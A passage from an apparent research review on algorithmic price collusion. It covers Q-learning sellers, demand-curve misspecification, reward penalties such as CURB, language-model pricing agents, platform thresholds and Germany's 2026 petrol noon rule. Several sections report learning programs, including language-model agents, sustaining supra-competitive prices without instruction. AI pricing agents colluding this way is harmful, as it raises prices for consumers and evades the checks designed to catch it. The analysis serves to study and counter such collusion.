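| 3 | High | Low | 0.304 / 0.322 | 0.304 / 0.326 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 0.304 / 0.307 | 0.304 / 0.310 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 0.304 / 0.295 | 0.304 / 0.297 |
| 6 | High | High | 0.309 / 0.295 | 0.309 / 0.297 |

From round 6 both sellers charge the high price, and their estimates for it rise each round until another experiment disturbs them. Neither seller remembers its rival's prices or gives any weight to the future, but someone who saw only the prices might conclude that seller 1 had undercut, seller 2 had punished it and the two had made peace.

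The sellers return to the high price because each has mostly charged it when its rival's price was also high, and has mostly charged the low price when its rival's was also low. Each seller therefore estimates the effect of both changing price, when it should estimate the effect of changing its own price alone. Banchio and Mantegazza show that this error persists because a seller learns slowly about prices it rarely charges. If sellers update every estimate at the same speed, the cycles disappear and the sellers stop choosing prices that are worse whatever the rival does.

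Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the update rule in this respect. In their simulations, a seller could update only the price it had charged, as in ordinary Q-learning, or it could also calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Under the fuller rule, the low price in the example above would earn more in every round, 0.368 against 0.337 or 0.223 against 0.118 depending on the rival's price, and the sellers would have no reason to return to the high price. In the simulations, prices fell to the competitive level under this rule when sellers cared only about the current round. Frick adds that the fuller rule also makes learning much faster. However, the seller needs an estimate of demand to calculate profits it never earned.

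The reward is the same under both rules, so an audit of the reward formula could not tell the two designs apart.

### The case for genuine collusion

Researchers call high prices "spurious" when they come from faulty learning and "genuine" when a reward-punishment scheme sustains them. The boundary between the two is unsettled. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) counts at least three different phenomena that researchers have called algorithmic collusion.

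Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that collusion can be spurious, noting that learning programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design or could not be an equilibrium. They deny that the sellers in their original experiment are an example. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), a reply to Asker and colleagues, they argue that the difference lies in how sellers explore. Some programs explore mechanically. For example, they might start with such high estimates of what every price will earn that they try one after another, dropping each when it earns less than expected. The sellers in the original experiment explored at random, and Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that such sellers learn genuinely collusive strategies even if they update only their estimate for the price they charged.

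In the original study, sellers charged much less when they lacked patience or memory, as one would expect if retaliation kept prices high. The 2026 retest does not overturn this part of the original evidence, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the discount factor at 0.95 and the memory at one round throughout. Their explanation for high prices still has to account for why patience and memory matter so much.

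They also accept part of the opposing case, describing the deterrence as incomplete because it works against a one-round price cut but fails against the best available plan. How much this matters depends on who might deviate. A manager who ran a one-week sale would lose money in 92% of the pairs tested. A firm that could copy its rival's program and calculate the best response would find a profitable deviation in nearly all of them.

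Frick's study of neural-network sellers provides the best recent evidence of punishment that works. Of the price cuts that lost money when they lasted one round, 83% also lost money when they lasted five, and the profitable exceptions gained only hundredths of a percent. In one pair that Frick examined closely, prices climbed back after a small cut, but after a larger one they fell to near the competitive level and stayed there. This is more like graduated punishment than the behavior of most of the Q-learning pairs, whose prices ended up in the same place after any cut.

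The five-round figure covers only the 36% of tested cuts that were unprofitable to begin with. Frick did not calculate the best possible deviation and leaves pairing sellers with unfamiliar rivals to future work, so Frick's sellers have not faced the two tests on which the Q-learning sellers did worst. The 2026 retest covers only Q-learning with tables, one demand formula and one level of patience. Its argument that prices must eventually settle or repeat applies only if the number of possible situations is finite, which is not the case for neural-network sellers with continuous prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether such sellers learn to retaliate.

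### Fitting a demand curve without the rival's price

Many firms use pricing programs much simpler than reinforcement learning. These programs estimate from past sales how demand responds to price, set the price predicted to earn the most, and repeat both steps as new sales come in. If the estimate leaves out rivals' prices, the program can react to a rival's price cut only through the cut's effect on its own firm's sales.

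Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied firms that price in this way. In their two-firm example production costs nothing, and a firm's average sales are

q₁ = 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂

The competitive price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1. Suppose both firms charge 0.70 and each sells 0.65. If firm 1 alone raises its price to 0.80, its sales fall to 0.55. If firm 2 happens to raise its price to 0.80 at the same time, firm 1 keeps some of the customers it would have lost, and its sales fall only to 0.60. A program that records only its own prices and sales will then estimate that the increase reduced sales by 0.05, half the true effect of its own price increase. The demand curve through its two observations is q = 1 − 0.5p, and the most profitable price on that curve is 1, the monopoly price.

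Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The program credits its own price with an effect that partly belongs to the rival's, and the error grows with how closely the two prices have moved together. The formulas in the paper give the following results for two firms with the same average price:

| Rival's average price change when a firm raises its own by 0.10 | Sales the program expects to lose | Price at which both firms settle |
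|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 1.00 |

Something must make the prices move together, since the firms do not communicate or watch each other. Baek and colleagues have each firm begin by setting random prices independently. Because these prices are not systematically correlated, the programs' first estimates of customers' sensitivity to price are about right. If both firms started with prices around 0.85, both programs will choose a price of about 0.71, so both firms will cut. Each firm's records now contain a period when both prices were high and another when both were lower. The next estimates therefore understate customers' sensitivity to price, and prices stop falling before they reach the competitive level.

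Starting too low can lead to even higher prices. If both firms begin below 2/3, both raise their prices, which creates the same correlation and bias. This bias halts falling prices but pushes rising prices higher. Baek and colleagues prove that if the initial experiments are very small and the process runs long enough, firms that start with the same average price below the competitive level end up at the monopoly price. Firms that start between the two levels stay roughly where they began.

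Prices do not always end up high. The proof requires every firm's initial average price to be above its best response to the others' average, or every firm's to be below it. With two firms, this condition holds for at least a quarter of the possible starting points. Larger initial experiments weaken the effect because they give each firm more evidence about its own price that is unrelated to its rival's. When firms start close to the competitive price, the outcome also depends on chance. In 2,500 simulations that began at an average price of 0.66, about a quarter stayed near the competitive price and the rest moved close to the monopoly price.

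The researchers also simulated landlords in Boston, using 801 representative rental homes and a more realistic model of how tenants choose. Rents ended above the competitive benchmark for most starting levels. The typical rent was already above it five rounds after the initial experiments ended, whereas the Q-learning sellers had needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. The simulation is not evidence about what Boston landlords actually do, because the researchers assumed the observed rents were competitive and set the landlords' costs to match.

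Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about similar programs. They call a seller oblivious if it ignores rivals' prices and informed if it uses them. The sellers keep experimenting by adding a small random amount to every price. If these amounts shrink over time, average prices settle at a level that depends on chance and may be competitive, close to monopoly or somewhere between. If the amounts stay the same size and are large enough relative to the bias, prices converge to the competitive level. The mathematical condition for this is strict, but prices also converged in 18 simulated markets that violated it by a wide margin.

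High prices among oblivious sellers also depended on how closely the sellers' experiments matched. Most simulations ended above the competitive price when two sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, but prices clustered around the competitive level when one experimented much more than the other. Wu and Zeevi therefore describe the high prices as "failures to learn" rather than collusion, and they doubt that real sellers would match each other's experiments so closely without coordinating.

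They further argue that firms have no lasting incentive to be oblivious. A seller that keeps experimenting loses a little profit in every round, while an informed seller can phase out its experiments and still reach the competitive profit. This assumes that oblivious sellers keep experimenting. If they all experiment briefly and then stop, as in the model of Baek and colleagues, they may all earn more than the competitive profit, and none would have an obvious reason to replace its program. The two papers describe the same mechanism but differ on how firms are likely to experiment, and researchers cannot settle that question with simulations.

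### A ban aimed at retaliation

If threats kept prices high, a regulator could try to remove the threats instead of regulating prices. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes detecting and dismantling the punishment structure in sellers' policies. It assumes that Q-learning sellers with collusive prices have implicitly learned a code of punishments, and relies on the original forced-cut experiment for support.

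The retest weakens that assumption, but the remedy could still be useful. Rivals in the two-firm market respond to a price cut in a way that makes a simple cut unprofitable, whatever produced that response. If the response disappeared, sellers that happened to undercut would profit, and prices might well fall. The remedy could not affect sellers that fit demand curves to their own sales, because their policies do not respond to a rival's price.

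Penalising retaliation would also require identifying it. In a price record, retaliation appears as a price cut that follows a rival's cut, but firms also make such cuts in ordinary competition to match a cheaper rival. An agent that loses reward for every such cut has less reason to compete. A hard constraint that hid rivals' prices from the program would make direct retaliation impossible, but the seller would then have to set prices without that information.

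Byrd's recogniser could score a trader's orders for spoofing without information about how anyone else had been trained. But even a perfect detector of collusion would need to be told which rival to assume. In the stranger test, the same policy, with the same reward and price list, led to high prices with a partner and nearly competitive prices with a stranger.

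## Penalty terms tried on the two-firm market

We can test whether a reward penalty captures tacit collusion by writing out specific penalties and calculating, for the two-firm market, which sellers each would apply to and how large it would be. Researchers have tested a few of these penalties in simulations. The figures for the others follow from the demand formula.

### A penalty on high prices

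The most direct penalty charges a seller for the amount by which its price exceeds the competitive price:

reward = (p₁ − 1)q₁ − λ × max(0, p₁ − 1.473)

In this market, a weight of λ = 0.5 is enough to deter prices above 1.473. A seller that charged more than that would lose reward in that round, whichever of the 15 listed prices its rival charged. The sellers would also lose reward if they raised prices together. At the monopoly price, each would keep about 0.11 after the penalty, half of what it earns at the competitive price. A hard constraint would be simpler still, since the designer could delete the 13 listed prices above 1.473.

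So if the designer knows the competitive price, a reward term can prevent prices above it. But this term is a price cap, and it applies whatever the reason for the high price. Suppose one seller charges 1.925 and the other replies with 1.66, the price that maximizes its profit for that round. The second seller is undercutting its rival, which competition policy is meant to encourage, but it still receives a penalty of 0.09.

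The cap also has to change with costs. If both sellers' unit cost rose from 1 to 1.5, the competitive price would rise to about 1.90, and a seller that kept to the old cap of 1.473 would lose money on every sale.

### A penalty on high profits

A designer could instead penalise profit above the competitive level of 0.223. This table compares the two penalties for four sellers, where only the first is colluding.

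| Seller | Price | Profit | Price penalty (λ = 0.5) | Profit above 0.223 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Either seller, when both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| A seller making its best reply to a rival at 1.925 | 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| A seller with a unit cost of 0.5, at competitive prices | 1.20 | 0.454 | 0 | 0.23 |
| A seller with a product of quality 2.5, at competitive prices | 1.70 | 0.454 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

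The colluding seller has the smallest excess profit of the four. A profit penalty would charge the low-cost seller twice as much as the colluding seller, even though the low-cost seller has the lowest price in the table, and would weaken its incentive to cut costs. The penalty would also fail to penalize collusion in a poor market. If the quality of both products fell from 2 to 1.65, two sellers charging the monopoly price would each earn less than 0.223 and incur no penalty.

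Either penalty would apply to the seller with the better product even when it prices competitively, because its competitive price is 1.70. Each seller therefore needs its own limit, and the right limit depends on its rival's costs and quality as well as its own.

### Two markets with the same price

The number 4 in the demand formula is 1/μ, where μ measures how different the two products seem to customers. As Calvano and colleagues explain, the products become perfect substitutes as μ approaches zero. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the conditions that the two benchmark prices satisfy when the sellers are identical:

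competitive price = cost + μ/(1 − q)

monopoly price = cost + μ/(1 − 2q)

Here q is each seller's share of all customers at the price in question. The same price can satisfy either condition, depending on μ. At a unit cost of 1, a price of 1.925 is the monopoly price in one market and the competitive price in another:

| | μ = 0.25 | μ ≈ 0.60 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price both sellers charge | 1.925 | 1.925 |
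| Sales per seller | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Profit per seller | 0.337 | 0.321 |
| Profit of a seller that cuts its price to 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.298 |
| Competitive price | 1.473 | 1.925 |
| Monopoly price | 1.925 | 2.32 |

Sellers in the second market compete as hard as sellers in the first market would at a price of 1.473. A price penalty set for the first market would still take 0.23 of the second-market sellers' 0.321 profit.

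A penalty computed from price, cost and sales could distinguish the two pairs only by the small difference in their sales, and that difference comes only from the numbers chosen for the example. If the products in the second market have a quality of 2.101 and μ is 0.5875, the competitive price is still 1.925 and each seller sells 0.365. Price, cost, sales and profit then match those of the colluding sellers, so any penalty calculated from them is the same for both pairs.

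The two markets differ in how customers would respond to prices that neither seller is charging. A cut to 1.66 would raise a seller's share of customers to 62% in the first market but only to about 45% in the second. While sellers are still experimenting, their sales provide some evidence of this response, which a designer could use to estimate μ and then calculate the competitive price. The estimate would have to account for the rival's price changes, or it could be wrong in the same way as the demand curves of sellers that ignore their rivals. Once both sellers have settled on a constant price, new sales provide no more evidence about μ.

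### A penalty on retaliation

A simple penalty on retaliation would subtract λ from a seller's reward whenever it cuts its price in the round after its rival has done so. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one cuts to 1.66. The other's most profitable single-round reply is about 1.55, so it would be penalized for competing. The penalty would not affect sellers that keep prices high without any threat, or sellers whose threat works so well that nobody undercuts.

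*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* tests a more refined version, called CURB. It looks at the last 500 rounds and compares the prices a seller charged after low prices by its rival with those it charged after high ones, where "low" means below the recent median. The measure is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × the sum over all prices of |frequency after low prices − frequency after high prices|

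TV is 0 if the seller chose the same mix of prices in both cases and 1 if the two sets of prices do not overlap. The seller's reward is its profit, as a fraction of monopoly profit, minus λ × TV. The penalty applies only if the seller's average price was lower after its rival's low prices.

A seller that charges the competitive price in every round incurs no penalty. But suppose the rival switches between 1.66 and 1.925 every 50 rounds, and the seller sets the most profitable price, expecting the rival to repeat its last price. The seller would charge about 1.55 after the low price and 1.66 after the high one. Its TV would be 1, the maximum, although it is not trying to punish the rival.

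In the simulations, Q-learning sellers reached a profit gain of 0.88 without CURB and 0.003 with CURB at a weight of λ = 0.2. A weight of 0.05 had almost no effect. With three sellers, the weight had to rise to 0.5 to bring the profit gain close to zero.

The penalty did not achieve this alone. Every 100 rounds, CURB also updates each seller's table with five invented experiences in which the seller undercuts and its rival does not respond. The penalty alone reduced profits only partly, and the invented experiences alone left them close to their original level. The penalty may have fallen short because it depends on a seller's whole policy, so in any one round it is about the same whichever price the seller chooses. A Q-learning seller decides by comparing prices, so a penalty that is about the same for all of them has little effect on its choice.

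The invented experiences give the seller that guidance, but CURB calculates the profits in them from the market's profit formula. A designer who has this formula can also calculate the competitive price, 1.473, and could penalise prices above it directly.

CURB's mathematical guarantee is that, with two sellers and a sufficiently large λ, if learning settles on a reward-punishment equilibrium, no punishment remains in it. The paper acknowledges that prices could still stay high, and leaves open whether its signal would be informative if something other than punishment kept them high.

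### Penalties that depend on the rival

If collusion belongs to the pair, a designer might base the penalty on what both sellers do, for example on their average price:

penalty = λ × max(0, (p₁ + p₂)/2 − 1.473)

When one of two sellers raises its price by 0.10, the average rises by only 0.05, so λ must be twice as large as before to discourage the increase equally. With λ = 1, a seller that charges 1.473 while its rival charges 1.925 would lose 0.23 of its 0.368 profit to the penalty, entirely because of the rival's price.

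Garra tested a penalty that depends partly on the average price. The penalty draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a cartel must pay damages if it is detected. The penalty in each round is φ × X, where X is the seller's accumulated overcharge. Each round, X becomes 90% of its previous value plus 15% of the latest overcharge, which is the amount by which the seller's price exceeds 1.473, multiplied by its sales. A seller pricing at or below 1.473 adds nothing to X.

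The detection probability φ depends on the two sellers' average price. It starts at 0.02 and rises when that average, on the scale of the collusion index, has exceeded 0.2 over the last 25 rounds. A sudden increase in the average price raises φ further.

The sellers were language models that saw their reduced profits but not the penalty rule. With the penalty, the collusion index fell from 0.57 to 0.08 under the instructions that had produced the higher prices. A warning about a regulator, with no actual penalty, lowered it to 0.24. Each average comes from only seven runs, and Garra describes the results as exploratory.

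The formula makes the monopoly price unattractive. Two sellers that held it for long enough would each keep about 0.17 per customer after the penalty, less than the 0.223 they would earn at the competitive price. They could still gain by coordinating, since each would keep 0.27 if both held a price of about 1.65. The penalty therefore does not fully explain why prices ended so close to the competitive level, and sellers that coordinated better might settle at higher prices.

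The penalty can also be larger for the seller with the lower price. If one seller kept its price at 1.925 and the other at 1.66, the penalty would be about 0.062 per round for the first and 0.075 for the second, because the second sells almost three times as much. The first would still lose a larger share of its profit.

Another penalty sets each seller's reward to its own profit minus its rival's. The two rewards always sum to zero, so no pair of prices can raise both, and the sellers have no reason to collude. This penalty is an exception to the idea that a penalty must contain a benchmark, such as the competitive price.

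However, this reward pushes prices too low. In a single round, both sellers would choose 1.25, far below the competitive price, and earn 0.122 each. Each would also gain as much reward from reducing its rival's profit as from increasing its own. If only one seller had this reward, it would charge about 1.27 and earn 0.16 instead of 0.223, so a firm has no reason to adopt the rule alone. A regulator would have to impose it on every firm and give each firm's program its rivals' profit figures.

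### Limits on memory and foresight

A designer could restrict the learning program instead of adding a penalty to its reward. In the original experiment, Q-learning sellers charged much less when they had no memory or little foresight. Such restrictions are easy to check in the program's settings.

Other programs have reached high prices without memory or foresight. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Firms with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than firms that had both.

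A cap on the discount factor also works only if the program has one. Frick's neural-network sellers maximise their average profit over time, with no discount factor, and some still learned to punish price cuts. Frick prefers this method partly because discount factors give odd results when prices change often. Even a factor of 0.99 per half hour makes a profit one year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of its value today.

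Even a fixed end date may not prevent collusion. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) simulates sellers with limited stock and a deadline, as airlines have. The sellers learned to collude, although in theory they should compete. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, so sellers should compete in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. They moved to competitive prices when the researchers deliberately destabilized their learning targets, which is again a change to the learning process. Restricting foresight would be harmful in such a market, since an airline needs to consider whether a seat sold cheaply today could fetch more tomorrow.

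A regulator could also require firms to use a type of program that provably reaches competitive prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* discusses both this approach and tests based on regret.

### Benchmark, counterfactuals and attribution

These attempts face separate obstacles, and removing one does not remove the others. The price and profit penalties lack a benchmark. They would work if someone supplied the right competitive price or profit level for each seller and updated it as costs, products and competitors changed. Having several learning agents does not make this impossible in principle.

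It is harder to establish what would have happened otherwise. With a correct benchmark price, the designer does not need to work out how customers would respond to other prices. But the benchmark does not show how a rival would respond to a price cut, and that response determines whether the high price is collusion in the narrower sense. A designer with access to both programs could force a cut and observe the response, but the result depends on which cut the designer tries. In the retest by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, most one-round cuts lost money, but the best available plan was nearly always profitable.

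Even a designer who knows the competitive price and both policies has trouble deciding which seller is responsible for the price, because neither policy alone determines it, as the stranger test showed. Penalizing each seller for its own price avoids this question, but it also penalizes a seller that undercuts to 1.66. Penalizing both for the average price assigns part of the penalty to a seller that never went above the competitive level.

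### Platforms and regulators that supply the benchmark

A firm that trains a pricing program may not know the competitive price, but it need not be the one to supply it. An online marketplace sees every seller's prices and sales and decides which offers customers see. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, gave this power to a learning program. The platform sets a threshold and hides any seller whose price exceeds it. For the seller, this works like a penalty equal to its entire profit:

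reward = (p₁ − c)q₁ if p₁ is at or below the threshold, and 0 otherwise

Two Q-learning sellers with a unit cost of 1 chose from five prices. The platform kept its rule fixed for 50,000 rounds while they adapted, then received a reward equal to consumers' benefit over 30 rounds. By the end of training, the platform displayed both sellers, and both charged the lowest price that still covered their cost, about 1.24. The platform had therefore learned to hold prices near cost, well below the competitive price of 1.473, rather than restore ordinary competition.

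The platform's performance depended on timing. When the platform and the sellers learned simultaneously, and the platform received its reward in every round, it did no better than a hand-written rule by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest. That rule shows customers only one seller, chosen based on its current and past prices. It lowers prices but reduces customers' choice.

Brero and colleagues also tested the effect of cost changes. A platform with one fixed threshold, trained at a cost of 1, produced no consumer benefit when the cost rose to 1.38 or 1.67. A threshold that varied with the sellers' current prices worked much better, provided the platform's training included random prices. It allowed higher prices when costs were higher and still limited collusion at the original cost. But a platform that treats high prices as possible evidence of high costs has to tolerate some high prices with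 other causes.

*FairMarket-RL* (2025) uses a language model as an outside judge. After each trading episode in a simulated market, the model scores how fairly the sellers treated buyers and one another, and the sellers receive a bonus that depends on the scores. One aim is to keep prices "reasonable". This leaves the choice of benchmark to the language model, which still needs a basis for judging a price of 1.925 reasonable in one market and excessive in another.

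A regulator might also take part in the market itself. In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, Abada and Lambin simulated a few competing Q-learning programs that traded electricity using batteries and reached apparently collusive outcomes. The researchers then added a player to maximise social welfare or minimise excess profits, but it had no significant disciplining effect. According to Brero and colleagues, welfare even fell below its level under collusion.

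The published version of this research, in *Artificial Intelligence*, has more hopeful findings. Abada and Lambin (2023) trace the high prices to imperfect exploration and find that a regulator may succeed by intervening while the programs are still learning, or by enforcing decentralised learning, in which each small battery operator has its own program.

Zhang's Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets* (2023), compared several remedies in Abada and Lambin's model and a simpler one. A welfare-maximising player again failed to help, as did hard limits on battery size and output. A suitable tax or a system of rewards and punishments did raise welfare, which is evidence that changing the programs' payoffs can work. Zhang assessed each remedy by calculating the equilibrium it should produce, which requires a model of the market's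 costs and demand.

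## German petrol stations: pricing software and the 2026 noon rule

In real markets, unlike simulated ones, researchers usually have to estimate demand and the competitive price. Germany's petrol stations are a useful case because they have had to report every price change since 2013. Many of them appear to have begun using pricing software in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) estimated how this affected their profit margins. In April 2026 a new law limited stations to one price increase a day, at noon. A designer could build the same rule into a single seller's software, so the German market also offers evidence on how such a limit affects prices.

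### A public record of pump prices

Germany introduced fuel price reporting in response to suspected tacit collusion. Regulators were worried about collusion and high fuel prices when the system began in August 2013, according to a draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) with the same title as the published article. A station that changes a price must report it in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the federal cartel office. Websites, phone apps and car navigation systems then display the prices so drivers can look for the cheapest station nearby.

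Public price reports also give sellers' pricing software training data and let it monitor rivals perfectly. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four researchers, point this out in their summary of its accepted version, an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The reports were meant to curb tacit collusion, but they may have given real pricing programs every rival's last price, which the simulated Q-learning sellers also had.

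The software's developers publish little about how it works. According to Clark and Ershov, the developers' promotional material describes programs that train on past prices, sales, costs and market conditions, set prices to maximise profit, and use the resulting sales to improve later decisions. Clark and Ershov expect many of these programs to use reinforcement learning. The developers also say that most customers let the software set prices without human intervention.

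### Inferring which stations used the software

No public record shows which stations adopted the software or when. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. The accepted version of the study uses four markers:

- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of the station's response to a rival's price change
- the response of its prices to changes in the crude oil price
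- the response of its prices to local weather

For each station and marker, the researchers tested every week as a possible turning point and kept the one where splitting the data into "before" and "after" periods most improved the fit. A station counted as an adopter if the best weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. For example, a station would count if it began changing its prices much more often in mid-June 2017 and responding to rivals much faster at the end of that month.

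Clark and Ershov report that about 20% of stations met this test. Some may have met it by coincidence, since one week has to fit best even at a station that changed nothing. The dates of the changes are better evidence, because most fall in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available in Germany, according to its developers' promotional material.

Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead. An ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways, or a station might buy it because a new rival was taking its customers. The researchers needed a reason for adoption that did not depend on the individual station, so they used its brand's decisions. Brand headquarters had helped stations pay for other technology, such as electronic payment, and might do the same for pricing software. These decisions were not public either, so the researchers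 used the share of a brand's stations that seemed to have adopted the software as a proxy.

Economists call an outside influence on adoption, such as a brand's support for the software, an instrument. As an invented example, suppose that stations of a brand that supports the software are 40 percentage points more likely to adopt it than stations of a brand that does not, and that their margins rise by 0.6 cents a litre more. If the brand affects margins only through adoption, the effect of adopting is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 cents a litre. But a brand that promotes the software might also change its pricing in other ways, and the estimate would include the effect of those changes. Errors in identifying adopters can bias the estimate too. If the true difference in adoption were 50 points, the effect would be 1.2 cents.

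The 2021 draft also used a second instrument, the availability and quality of broadband near each station. Most of the software runs on remote servers and is of little use without a fast connection. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

### Higher margins where every station adopted

The estimates changed between the draft and the accepted version, along with the markers:

| | 2021 draft | Accepted version |
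|---|---:|---:|
| Markers of adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Stations classed as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average increase in margins after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Increase where every station in a small market adopted | about 38% | almost 40% |
| Small markets covered | two stations | two or three stations |

In both, margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in small markets they rose only if every station adopted the pricing software. Assad and colleagues report these findings in the published abstract.

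In the draft, margins rose by an average of 9%, or 0.8 cents a litre, so a typical margin was about 9 cents. Where both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. Clark and Ershov note that other researchers have attributed increases of about this size to coordination between petrol stations.

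Software can also raise profits without collusion, by predicting demand better. That should have helped stations without competitors too, but the draft found no significant change in the average margins of stations that were alone in their postcode, and their highest prices fell. This is good evidence that the software raised margins by weakening competition, although a station alone in its postcode may still have a rival just across the boundary.

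Margins did not change in markets where only one of two stations adopted the software, and this result is more important for the design of a penalty. An inspector who examined one station's software could not have predicted its effect on margins without knowing how the other station set its prices. The same was true in the two-firm market when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers with strangers.

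The increase would also be hard to see in one station's prices, because it was a few cents a litre and oil prices and local costs change constantly. Assad and colleagues needed three years of prices from every station in the country to estimate it.

### Faster responses to price cuts

The researchers also examined how stations responded to each other, because higher margins alone do not show how the software weakened competition. According to Clark and Ershov, once every station in a market had adopted the software, a station was more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but its response to price rises did not change. They also report in the draft that in two-station markets the more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

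A fast response can make undercutting unprofitable without a price war. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 9 cents and so earn €9 an hour. One of them cuts its price by a cent and sells 150 litres an hour, which earns it €12. Once the other matches the cut, each sells 100 litres at a margin of 8 cents and earns €8. If both prices return to their old level four hours after the cut, the result for the station that made it depends on how quickly its rival responded:

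| Time until the rival matches the cut | Extra profit before the match | Lost profit afterwards | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 hours | €6.00 | €2.00 | +€4.00 |
| 1 hour | €3.00 | €3.00 | €0.00 |
| 10 minutes | €0.50 | €3.83 | −€3.33 |

Matching the cut is more profitable for the rival, so it gives up nothing to punish the cut. If it kept its price and sold only 60 litres an hour, it would earn €5.40 an hour, compared with €8 if it matched. Such matching is ordinary competition, but when it is fast, it removes the reason to cut prices in the first place.

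In one respect, the German evidence fits deterrence better than the simulations do. Most of the simulated Q-learning sellers cut their prices whether a rival had raised or cut its own, whereas the German stations became quicker to respond to rivals' cuts but not to their increases. A price-matching policy that Shell introduced in 2015 is unlikely to explain this change, because it began about two years before most stations adopted the software.

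In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs needed this time to learn that undercutting was unprofitable. The simulated Q-learning sellers needed decades of hourly pricing, although real programs start with historical data.

The delay is weaker evidence than the increase. It comes from the version with three markers, and Clark and Ershov leave it out of their summary. The draft's data ended in December 2018, about a year and a half after most stations adopted, so in most markets the delayed increase could be observed for only about six months. A delay could also have other causes, such as managers giving the software more freedom as they came to trust it.

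### Tacit collusion or a shared supplier

The researchers never saw a program's policy and could not force a station to cut its price, whereas Calvano and colleagues could force price cuts on their simulated sellers. The researchers therefore cannot establish that a threat of retaliation kept margins high. The draft cites a model by Brown and MacKay in which firms that compete through pricing algorithms charge more without colluding, and work by Hansen, Misra and Pai on high prices caused by correlated mistakes. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

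Rival stations may also have bought the same software. If one supplier used data from all its customers to set their prices, it could coordinate them. Margins would then rise only where every station had adopted the software, as the researchers found. Competition law may treat a shared supplier differently from programs that learned separately. The remedy could also differ, because a supplier that serves both stations can examine and restrict their pricing policies together, while the designer of a single station's software cannot. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software to learn which stations share a supplier.

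### The noon rule

By early 2026 German stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of daily price cycles had risen from one to seven or eight since the reporting system began. In each cycle, prices jumped and then gradually fell. Klein's simulated sellers produced a similar pattern when they took turns setting prices.

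Drivers found it hard to tell when to buy. In a 2025 motion to the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg called for measures to make fuel prices more transparent and gave Austria's noon rule as an example. The proposal became law after the Iran war drove up fuel prices in March 2026.

The Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's federal law gazette, published the noon rule as *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026). From 1 April, petrol stations and the companies that set their prices could raise a price only once a day, at noon, but could lower prices at any time. Anyone who broke the rule intentionally or through negligence faced a fine of up to €100,000.

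A firm could in principle decide to risk the fine, but it can make the rule a hard constraint on its pricing program. It can do this by allowing the program to choose only the current price or a lower one at any time other than noon.

The rule also avoids the problems that make collusion hard to penalise. An inspector can check compliance using only one station's prices and the times it set them, without knowing the station's costs, its rivals' policies or the competitive price.

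The German government describes the rule's aim as more reliable price information for drivers in its *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), a reply to questions in parliament. The rule was not designed to stop collusion between pricing programs. The government reports that the average number of price changes fell from between 20 and 22 a day to 6 or 7.

Another part of the same law limits how high prices can be, but only in markets upstream of the pump, such as wholesale. It forbids fuel suppliers with market power from charging prices that unreasonably exceed their costs. In a case before the cartel office, the supplier has to prove its costs and can include only those that would arise under competition. Unlike the noon rule, this provision needs a cost benchmark, and the supplier has to do much of the work of providing it.

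### How a limit on price rises can affect prices

Economic theory does not settle whether a noon rule lowers or raises average prices. According to Jung and colleagues, the rule could prevent opportunistic increases and help drivers buy at cheap times, but it could also make tacit coordination easier because rivals' prices become more predictable.

Even without coordinating with others, a station has a reason to start high at noon. Suppose the best price at noon is 205 cents, but by 3 p.m. it will be either 200 or 210, depending on costs and demand. Under free pricing, the station can charge 205 and adjust later. Under the rule, it cannot go from 205 to 210 that afternoon, so it may charge 210 at noon and cut the price later if needed. Drivers then pay 5 cents more for three hours. A station that starts too low cannot raise its price until the next day, which benefits drivers, so the overall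 effect depends on whether stations try harder to avoid starting too high or too low.

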